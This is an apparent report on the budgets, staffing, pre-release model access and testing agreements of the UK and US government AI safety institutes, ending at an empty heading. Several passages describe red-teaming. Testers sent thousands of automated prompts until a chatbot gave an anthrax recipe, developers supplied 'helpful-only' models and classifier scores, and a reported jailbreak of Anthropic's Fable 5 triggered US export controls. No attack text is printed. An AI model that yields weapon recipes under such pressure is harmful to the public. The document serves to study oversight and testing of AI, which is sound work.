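# In-kind resources of government AI safety institutes: model access, compute, secondments and staff from AI developers

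## The institutes and what their budgets leave out

Government AI safety institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as giving workable help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and report their findings to ministers and officials. Britain and the United States both announced theirs in the autumn of 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. The most capable models belong to a handful of companies, known as developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

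The published budget of a government AI safety institute is a poor guide to what it can do. Its staff test models it has not bought, sometimes on computers that another part of government paid for. Some of the staff are paid by other employers, and others could earn much more at an AI developer. Valuing these resources requires some idea of what the institutes are and how much money they have.

### The UK institute

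The British body, now the AI Security Institute, began in 2023 as a taskforce under the then Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. The earliest post listed on its website, dated 7 September 2023, is a report that the taskforce, then eleven weeks old, had recruited an advisory board and several professors. By early November, when Sunak's government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce was becoming a permanent AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers.

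The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a release from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", so it is hard to tell how much of this was relabelling.

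Its parent department has changed too. In the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, the government announced that it would share out DSIT's functions among other departments and that the institute "will move to the Cabinet Office". Neither that sheet nor any later announcement gives a completion date. On the institute's website, the footer under the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), which the institute's two directors published on 30 November, still places it in DSIT, but the footer is probably out of date. The Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment at the institute in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), so it probably runs the institute now. Legally, the institute is a research organisation inside a department, so a Prime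 Minister's reorganisation was enough to move it.

The AI Security Institute lists its tasks as tracking AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and researching safeguards and control. It also works with developers, briefs policymakers and shares findings with allied governments.

### The US centre

The American body has had three names in three years. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, described its beginnings in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). In 2023 the leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would let the government test their newest models before release. Vice-President Kamala Harris then announced at the Bletchley summit that a US AI Safety Institute would design and run the tests. The Commerce Department chose a director in February 2024 and hired the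 institute's first few staff that spring.

The second Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats as a turn away from "safety". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That name fits President Trump's earlier order that federal agencies call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's hurry to comply.

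Through all this the centre has stayed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Press reports sometimes call it an independent division of the department, which is misleading. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page, the agency places the centre "within NIST", and since the last director resigned in 2026 the head of NIST has doubled as acting director. (Former officials say that the White House has lately asked the centre's staff to report to it informally as well.)

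The centre's tasks overlap with those of the UK institute but are more commercial and strategic. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits the centre to voluntary agreements with developers and to unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gives the centre the tasks of assessing adversary countries' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed support for AI adoption across the US economy first among the centre's focus areas.

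Congress has never written any of these jobs into law. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a bill before the House Science Committee that would do so. Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can rename, redirect or close the centre.

### No power to compel

Neither the US centre nor the UK institute can order a developer to hand over a model. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, and British ministers therefore speak of cooperation rather than obligation. At the end of November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister "asks" companies to work with the institute and "is offering" them its expertise. The month before, the AI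 minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of weeks of work with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to unreleased models, in a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

The institutes also do not license anything. Reich recalled that he and his colleagues worried that people would mistake a completed test for government certification that a model was safe, when the tests covered a narrow range of risks and did not address ordinary uses of the model. Developers share models under voluntary agreements and can release them whatever the testers find, unless another part of government intervenes.

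### Money and staff

The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) contains the comparison most readers will have seen. It puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Both the budget figure and the ratio need some checking.

Congress appropriates the $10 million. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by adding a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. When Reich spoke in March 2025, Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, which relied on what he called "couch change" from elsewhere in the Commerce budget. The bill before the Science Committee would raise its funding to $20 million. NIST's page for the centre gives no budget, so the American total comes from reporting.

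Press reports give three different figures for the UK institute's funding. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 carried by The Indian Express, gives £360 million in government money, apparently a running total. *AI oversight*, an opinion piece published by Mint in September, gives £240 million granted in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The last two figures probably overlap, since £240 million would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year, roughly the length of a government spending settlement.

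The annual UK figure is the right comparison for the American one. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, £66 million is about $88 million. Ten million dollars is between an eighth and a ninth of that, which is consistent with the Associated Press ratio. Transformer gives the UK institute "almost six times" the funding of the US centre because it uses the same UK figure but counts the loan in the US total, and $88 million is 5.9 times $15 million.

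The most recent official figure is an additional £120 million, which the government promised the institute on 24 October in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The release gives no period for this sum, although it gives one for the much smaller grant to another body, the AI Economics Institute, so it would be rash to turn the £120 million into an annual budget. The Associated Press repeated its one-eighth ratio on 30 November in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and that ratio still matched the old £66 million.

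Headcounts are vaguer. The AI Security Institute claimed over 100 technical staff on its website in July 2026, while the New York Times had counted roughly 100 employees of all kinds two months earlier. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because an institute with over 100 technical staff would also have policy and administrative staff. NIST's page for the US centre gives no headcount. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. That would put the centre at about 30 people if the ratio was based on a UK figure of 100, and possibly more if it was based on the UK institute's full payroll.

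### What a model evaluation needs

An evaluation starts from a worry, for example that a model could guide a novice through making anthrax. Specialists turn the worry into questions or tasks. Software runs these on the model, usually many times, and a program, a second model or a human expert grades the results. In April 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, its software framework for this, for anyone to use. Inspect manages the prompts, lets the model under test use tools, runs conversations of several turns and can have one model grade another.

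Testers also attack a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. The New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts do this. The chatbot declined to list the ingredients for anthrax, so the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. After such tests, the testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer tries to fix the weakness.

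AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, take more work to test. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists may pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way. Catching such mistakes requires examining every step the agent took.

This is why an institute needs a model, computing power and specialists at the same time. If the institute gets the model only on release day, its specialists are studying something the public already has. If it is short of computing power, they can send only a few dozen prompts, while the anthrax attack took thousands. Without specialists who can tell a recipe that would work from one that merely sounds right, the model's answers about anthrax are of little use. A bigger budget buys more computing power and, within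 limits, more specialists, but it can't buy an unreleased model because the developer isn't selling one.

### Three kinds of in-kind resource

An in-kind resource is something of value that an institute uses without paying the market price from its own budget. Time on a state supercomputer is therefore in kind if another department's budget covers it, even though taxpayers still pay. When an institute buys something below the market price, the amount it saves also counts.

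The first group is gifts from companies, which include access to models, especially before release, and credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models or computers. The UK institute advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants. The best example of how large credits can be is the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a neighbour of the institute. It will have £100 million of public money and, according to HM Treasury, up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. On paper, the companies are contributing twice as much as the state. They may contribute less in practice, because £200 million is a maximum and credits presumably cost the developer less to provide than their face value. Early access is even harder to value because a model that nobody can yet buy has no market price.

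The second group consists of transfers from other public bodies, such as supercomputer time and officials on loan. Transfers can also cross borders. In a partnership signed in April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to share access to models and allow transfers of expert staff. Transfers let an institute do more without adding to the resources of government as a whole, so a tally of public spending on AI testing could count them twice.

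Reich's own appointment does not fit neatly into one group. US law lets outside organisations, often universities or foundations, pay for a person to work as a full-time federal employee, and Stanford lent him to the institute at no cost to the government. Because Stanford is a private university, this was not a transfer between public bodies. But Stanford had no frontier model awaiting a test, so the main concern about company gifts does not apply. For most purposes he belongs with the loaned officials, although his work was privately funded.

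Pay is the third group, and it is only partly in kind. The budget includes salaries but leaves out the income that recruits give up by not working for a developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would pay an engineer £300,000 and the institute pays her £120,000. The accounts show only £120,000 for skills with a market price of £300,000, and the engineer covers the other £180,000 by accepting lower pay. Xander Davies, the Harvard graduate who leads the institute's attacks on safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Individuals provide this subsidy, and they can end it at any time by leaving.

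## How pre-release access to models works

Most of the terms on which developers share unreleased models with the institutes are secret. The British government has published short memoranda with three developers, but these are statements of intent, not rules for running a test. The American government has announced its agreements but does not appear to have published any of them. The tests are better documented. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their work with both institutes in some detail, and the institutes have reported on a few models.

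### The promises of 2023

Access began with promises from developers, and American developers made theirs to the Biden White House in 2023. By that autumn, the British government was asking developers about their safety policies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces the company's answers of 5 October 2023, which covered nine areas, including testing models and sharing information about them. The Bletchley summit followed a month later. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that it saw "real engagement from the leading companies" after what it called "the testing agreement at Bletchley". The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented the April 2024 partnership between the UK and US institutes as a way to follow through on the summit's commitments.

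A company can promise to let a government test a model without saying which version it will supply, how long before release the testers will get it, or what they may disclose afterwards. It can therefore keep the promise while giving the testers very little.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it disclosed that the UK institute had tested "a near-final model" and shared its results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the UK institute had received the shallowest possible access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. It also raised the concern that testers with so little access would miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time, would eventually find. Anthropic's silence was weak evidence that access was shallow, but the concern was fair, and the later agreements partly addressed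 it.

### The American memoranda of August 2024

The US institute signed separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's announcement of 29 August, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company "prior to and following their public release". The parties would also work together on research into how to measure and reduce risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

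These agreements date from 2024, though some summaries say September 2025. The mistake probably comes from two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025 about their work with the institutes, which NIST then publicised. Both companies were describing work already under way, and OpenAI wrote that it had been a partner of the US centre "for more than a year".

Soon afterwards, the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records the first test.

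### The British memoranda

The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They mostly cover subjects such as public services, scientific research and economic growth, and each has about a paragraph on the UK institute.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is the vaguest on testing. In it, the parties say they will "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but it does not mention access to models. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* goes a little further, since work with the institute "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind made the firmest offer. Under the government's *Memorandum of Understanding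 between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum does not specify whether that means access before release, or over whom the institute has priority. It runs for 36 months, so it should lapse around December 2028.

None of the three is legally binding, so a developer can leave the institute out of a particular test. Anthropic reportedly did this with Mythos 5.1 in 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

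It would be a mistake to treat these memoranda as the agreements that govern testing. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before any of the three existed. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts both refer to a partnership with the institute that was already running. All three are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, a lawyer's phrase meaning that they leave any such contracts untouched. Lawyers add the phrase out of habit, so it does not prove that there is a contract. But Anthropic has written of its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, and OpenAI of a voluntary agreement with each. The working terms are presumably in those documents, which are not public. (Dataconomy (2024) mentions a deal between OpenAI and the UK institute in June 2024. It is a thin source, though the date would fit.)

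On 5 May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards and study how society can withstand harm from AI.

### The American agreements of May 2026

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which CAISI, the US centre, would test models before release and carry out "targeted research". Including OpenAI and Anthropic, five developers then had agreements with the centre.

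The centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements. NIST attributed this to directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, and MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* attributes it to Trump administration priorities. The new wording does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre gained or lost access.

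By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). That is a lot for an office of perhaps 30 people. But the figure isn't limited to pre-release tests, because the centre also examines models after their release, and its official tasks include assessing the AI systems of adversary countries. Developers may have lent it far fewer than 40 unreleased models.

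### The White House framework of August 2026

In May NIST described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the lead on a new form of testing to other agencies. His executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, which developers could use to show the government their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, would decide which models were capable enough, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order names NIST as one of several bodies to consult but does not mention the US centre.

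Developers who take part may give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". These partners are outside organisations that developers and the government choose together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. They may have a model for some time before the public does, so press reports that describe the period as 30 days before release, as many do, are not quite accurate. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, counts the cut as a minor win for the industry. The order also rules out compulsory licensing of models.

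The administration finished the framework by its deadline but declined to publish it. The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, which outsiders had expected to see. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details.

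Most public information about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private. It covers those that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers and officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version.

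It is less clear how far the companies have committed themselves. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), published six days later, notes that the White House announced no agreements. These reports can both be right if the companies agreed at the meeting but signed nothing. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said the companies had yet to see details. The companies may have seen the draft but not the final text.

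It is also unclear how much the framework adds. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations that were already taking place. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as cybersecurity assessments, so it seems narrower than the US centre's work. If so, biological and chemical testing would stay with the centre under its own agreements.

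### What the developer hands over

Between May and August 2025, the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. This is the best-documented test, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes it in detail.

OpenAI gave the institute's testers non-public prototypes of its safeguards and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It also gave them "helpful-only" models, which lack certain guardrails and so answer requests the normal product would refuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing so that the institute could examine the others one at a time.

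The institute then tested a prototype and reported its weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. These rounds continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to what the testers found.

Anthropic gave both institutes a similar package. It says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it supplied several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It provided models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, and gave the testers documents on how the safeguards were built and where they had failed before. The testers could also see the scores the filters assigned to each exchange. The teams were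 in touch every day at critical moments.

These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in appearing generous, but the UK AI Security Institute has confirmed the main point. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with the "in-depth model access" the work needed, including non-public tools and safeguard details.

Developers help institutes attack their models partly because a tester who starts with inside knowledge finds weaknesses faster. This help also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers would have none of these advantages, so the institute could find failures that a malicious user would struggle to reach. A successful attack under these conditions shows that a weakness exists, but it is much poorer evidence of how likely an outsider is to find it.

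### Levels of access

Testers can have four broad levels of access to a model. Each one lets them answer questions that the level before it leaves open.

| Level | What testers have | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The ability to send prompts and read the answers | What a user could get from the model |
| Reasoning traces and safeguard information | The model's or monitor's written reasoning, filter scores, design documents | Why a safeguard failed, and whether the fault is in its design |
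| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further on chosen examples | Whether extra training would remove its refusals or bring out hidden skills |
| Model weights | A copy of the numbers that make up the trained model | How the model works inside, and how it behaves after any change the testers care to make |

For some questions, the version of the model matters more than the level of access. If a tester who can only query a model asks for help with a nerve agent and the model declines, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and is refusing. A version with reduced safeguards largely removes this problem without deeper access, because it will usually try to answer. Anthropic found such versions useful because they let testers score harmful answers precisely and measure what the model could do.

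Testers can estimate many dangerous abilities by querying a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Queries alone are less useful for judging the safeguards themselves. A tester who sees only that a filter let a request through knows that it failed once. If she can also see the filter's score, she knows whether it nearly blocked the request or gave it a score nowhere near the blocking threshold, and the developer would need a different fix in each case.

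Fine-tuning and weights matter most for finding out what a model could do after further training. A short course of training might bring out a skill that prompting doesn't. Thieves who stole the weights could also train away the model's refusals, so a government needs to try this itself to know how bad a theft would be. With the weights on its own computers, an institute could run these tests without the developer watching, and could repeat them years later, when the developer has retired the model.

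Both institutes have clearly had the first two levels of access. They have queried unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, received versions with reduced safeguards from at least one of the two companies, and seen information about safeguards. OpenAI says it shared reasoning traces from its safety monitors with the UK institute. It does not mention sharing traces from the monitored models, which would be more useful for investigating whether those models were deceptive. Neither company mentions letting the institutes fine-tune models or giving them weights. Either may still have happened, but both companies were listing ways they had been forthcoming and would have had reason to include it.

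The companies' caution about weights is understandable, because a stolen copy would give a competitor or a hostile state the finished model. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a paper published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, presents a matrix of access types and their risks. The matrix, developed in workshops, covers only closed models, since anyone can already download the weights of an open one.

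### Where the model runs and for how long

The model probably usually stays with the developer, and the testers reach it remotely. OpenAI disabled its system for banning accounts while the UK institute was at work, which only makes sense if the testers were using accounts on OpenAI's service. Remote access protects the weights, but it also means that an institute's test questions pass through a company's computers, which is awkward if the questions draw on secret knowledge about weapons. OpenAI's moderation system raised flags on the institute's attempts, so they were at least being scanned automatically. It is not public whether OpenAI's employees could read them too. It is also unclear whose computers would hold the models in the "high-security environments" of the August framework.

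Testing periods before release are short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects dates from developers' and testers' own documents. The UK institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model on Monday 29 September, so the institute had five working days before launch.

Private testers have had about as much time. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. Across the field, pre-release access has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

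A week is enough time to run existing tests, but not to design new ones for an unexpected ability or to repeat a test that broke. For example, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the version OpenAI supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to adjust their own software to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. The institutes called their findings preliminary and mentioned the limited time, but did not say how many days they had.

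The safeguard tests of 2025 lasted far longer. OpenAI and the UK institute worked together for about three months without tying the work to a single launch. Longer tests take more of a developer's staff time and may delay a product, so a company will be more willing to extend a test that helps it fix something than one that measures how dangerous the model is, which may only give it bad news just before launch.

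The 30-day maximum in the White House framework would be more than four times as long as the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When testers get a nearly finished model, as is preferred, their results describe what the public will get, and they avoid the sort of trouble they had with o1. But a developer who learns of a serious weakness at that stage has little time to fix it without postponing the release. Testing an early version leaves more time for fixes, but the results may not hold for the released model. Anthropic avoids having to choose by supplying models at several stages of development.

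### Who pays for running the model

It is not publicly clear who pays for an institute's use of a model before release. The Google DeepMind memorandum "does not create any financial commitments", so it does not commit Google to providing free use or the British government to paying. The Anthropic memorandum and NIST's 2024 announcement do not address costs.

The developer probably bears most of the expense of a safeguard test. OpenAI is very unlikely to have had a list price for a private prototype with custom settings, and its engineers did "bespoke work" to set one up. Their time was itself a contribution, whoever paid for the computing. Who pays is harder to guess when an institute simply sends queries to a nearly finished model. The developer might waive the charge, or the institute might pay the usual rate or use credits. The difference could be significant for the US centre, which has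 a small budget, because a test can take thousands of prompts.

### Who sees the results

Developers see the institutes' findings early, and this feedback is much of what they get in return for access. In 2024 the US institute planned to work with the UK institute to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models", and it shared the o1 findings with OpenAI before the release. When the US centre found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed them within one business day. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also describes working with companies to strengthen safeguards using the findings.

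Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with the cyber tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biological ones. The institute had formalised such help the month before. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group through which agencies lend experts and equipment for testing. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They presumably see at least the results of the tests they help to run, so a developer that signs with the centre is showing its model to much more of the government than one small office.

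The British and American institutes also exchange results. The UK institute shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US institute two months before the US institute had an agreement with Anthropic.

### Who may publish, and which terms are secret

The public sees only part of the results, and sees them later. The institutes published their o1 findings on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after the model's release. The American institute included its biological findings, but the UK institute said it was "not publishing" its own at that time. The UK AI Security Institute has said more generally that it cannot release everything because results "often contain sensitive material". That is a good reason to withhold biological findings, since a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone misuse it. But a confidentiality agreement with a developer would also keep findings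 unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

The companies published most of the information about the 2025 safeguard tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a long account, and the UK institute published a short post that directed readers to them. Even the institute's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger reached the public through OpenAI's account. Such arrangements mean that outsiders know most about the tests that developers were willing to discuss.

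The published confidentiality terms give little detail. The fullest are in Trump's executive order, which makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order leaves the specifics to the framework, which is unpublished. The Google DeepMind memorandum's only rules on handling information concern data protection and personal data. The Anthropic memorandum has no confidentiality terms.

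The detailed conditions of the American centre's agreements with all five developers are secret, as is the threshold at which a model falls under the White House framework. Anything the British institute has agreed with developers beyond the published memoranda is also secret. The most important unknown in both countries is whether a developer may read an institute's report before publication, ask for cuts, or block its release. Neither NIST's 2024 announcement nor the British memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind specify this.

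## When access was refused, delayed or withdrawn

The UK institute has several times lacked access to a model it expected to test. In 2024 and 2025, developers were slow to provide access. In 2026, the American government intervened twice, with a legal order in June and a reported request in September. The institute can do much less about a foreign government's intervention than about a company's delay.

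### Slow starts in 2024 and 2025

Leading developers promised in 2023 to let the UK institute test their models, but press reports the following spring said they had not given it access. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, while OpenAI had shared models it had already launched and may or may not have shared any before launch.

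The companies' defence was that testing before deployment was hard. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico in April 2024 that it was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". As Haven notes, a company needs a secure way to show a government its model without exposing trade secrets, and has to fit the tests into a product schedule. Each new national institute adds to the work. These difficulties were real, but they could evidently be overcome, since the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet about two months after Clark spoke.

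The developers controlled access in these cases. The institute could keep asking for it, and this had more or less worked by December 2024, when the institute tested OpenAI's o1 before release. The companies' promises were too vague for the institute to easily accuse a slow company of breaking them.

The 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about when the company had shared the model with the institute. The British government does little to settle such disputes. In January 2026 a parliamentarian, assuming that Google DeepMind had shared the later Gemini 3 before release, asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models. Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This discretion may make developers more willing to cooperate,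 but it also deprives the institute of one of its few sanctions, because a company that withholds a model risks little embarrassment if ministers won't disclose it.

Ministers had already had a chance to promise the institute legal powers in July 2025, when they were asked about them in a parliamentary question. The minister Feryal Clark answered that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That principle is reasonable for a bank's chatbot or a hospital's diagnostic software, but it does not help anyone who wants to test an unreleased model, which has no point of use yet.

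### Three models called Mythos

Most of the access problems in 2026 involved Anthropic's Mythos models, which press reports tend to confuse with one another. ITPro, for example, reported that the institute received Mythos 5 in April, but the model released that month was Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 came in June as an upgrade. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, which the company sells to the public, but that Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same relationship.

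| Model | Released | First users | UK institute's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | A small group of partners | Tested it by mid-April |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Tested it, and tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Selected US organisations | None before release |

The April test is mainly useful as a baseline. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April, cited the institute's results on a model that Anthropic had announced only the week before. The voluntary arrangement was then working well enough for ministers to base public warnings on the results.

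### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

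The government gave no official explanation at first. Its letter cited powers to control exports of technology that might reach a foreign military or spy agency, according to a press report posted by the Office of Representative Liccardo. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other companies' public models could find them too. It added that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted the process to be transparent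 and set out in law.

Anthropic complied despite doubts about the order's legal basis. Export-control experts cited by Dawn said that the export regulations do not control remote access, which is how users generally reach AI models. If they were right, the department may have lacked the authority it claimed. In August, five senators were still asking which laws the administration would rely on for future restrictions and how a company could challenge one, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

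The two sides settled the matter in private. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). According to ITPro's summary of the settlement, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access. If that is right, the government had more access after the dispute than before it.

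According to the senators' letter, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. There was no public order, but DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to vetted partners.

The order did less immediate harm to the UK institute than it might have, because the institute had already done some of its testing. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That statement described access in May, whereas the order restricted what foreigners could use from 12 June. Its wording would have covered the institute's British staff, and it is not clear whether they had access to either model during the 18 days from 12 June.

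The American government controlled access, and Anthropic could not lawfully have made an exception. British ministers could lobby Washington, but the institute could do very little. It probably used the models remotely, so it would have lost access as soon as Anthropic switched them off. A copy of the weights on a British computer would have kept working, whatever the legal position. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis published that month by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued more broadly that access companies offer voluntarily "can also be commanded".

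### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

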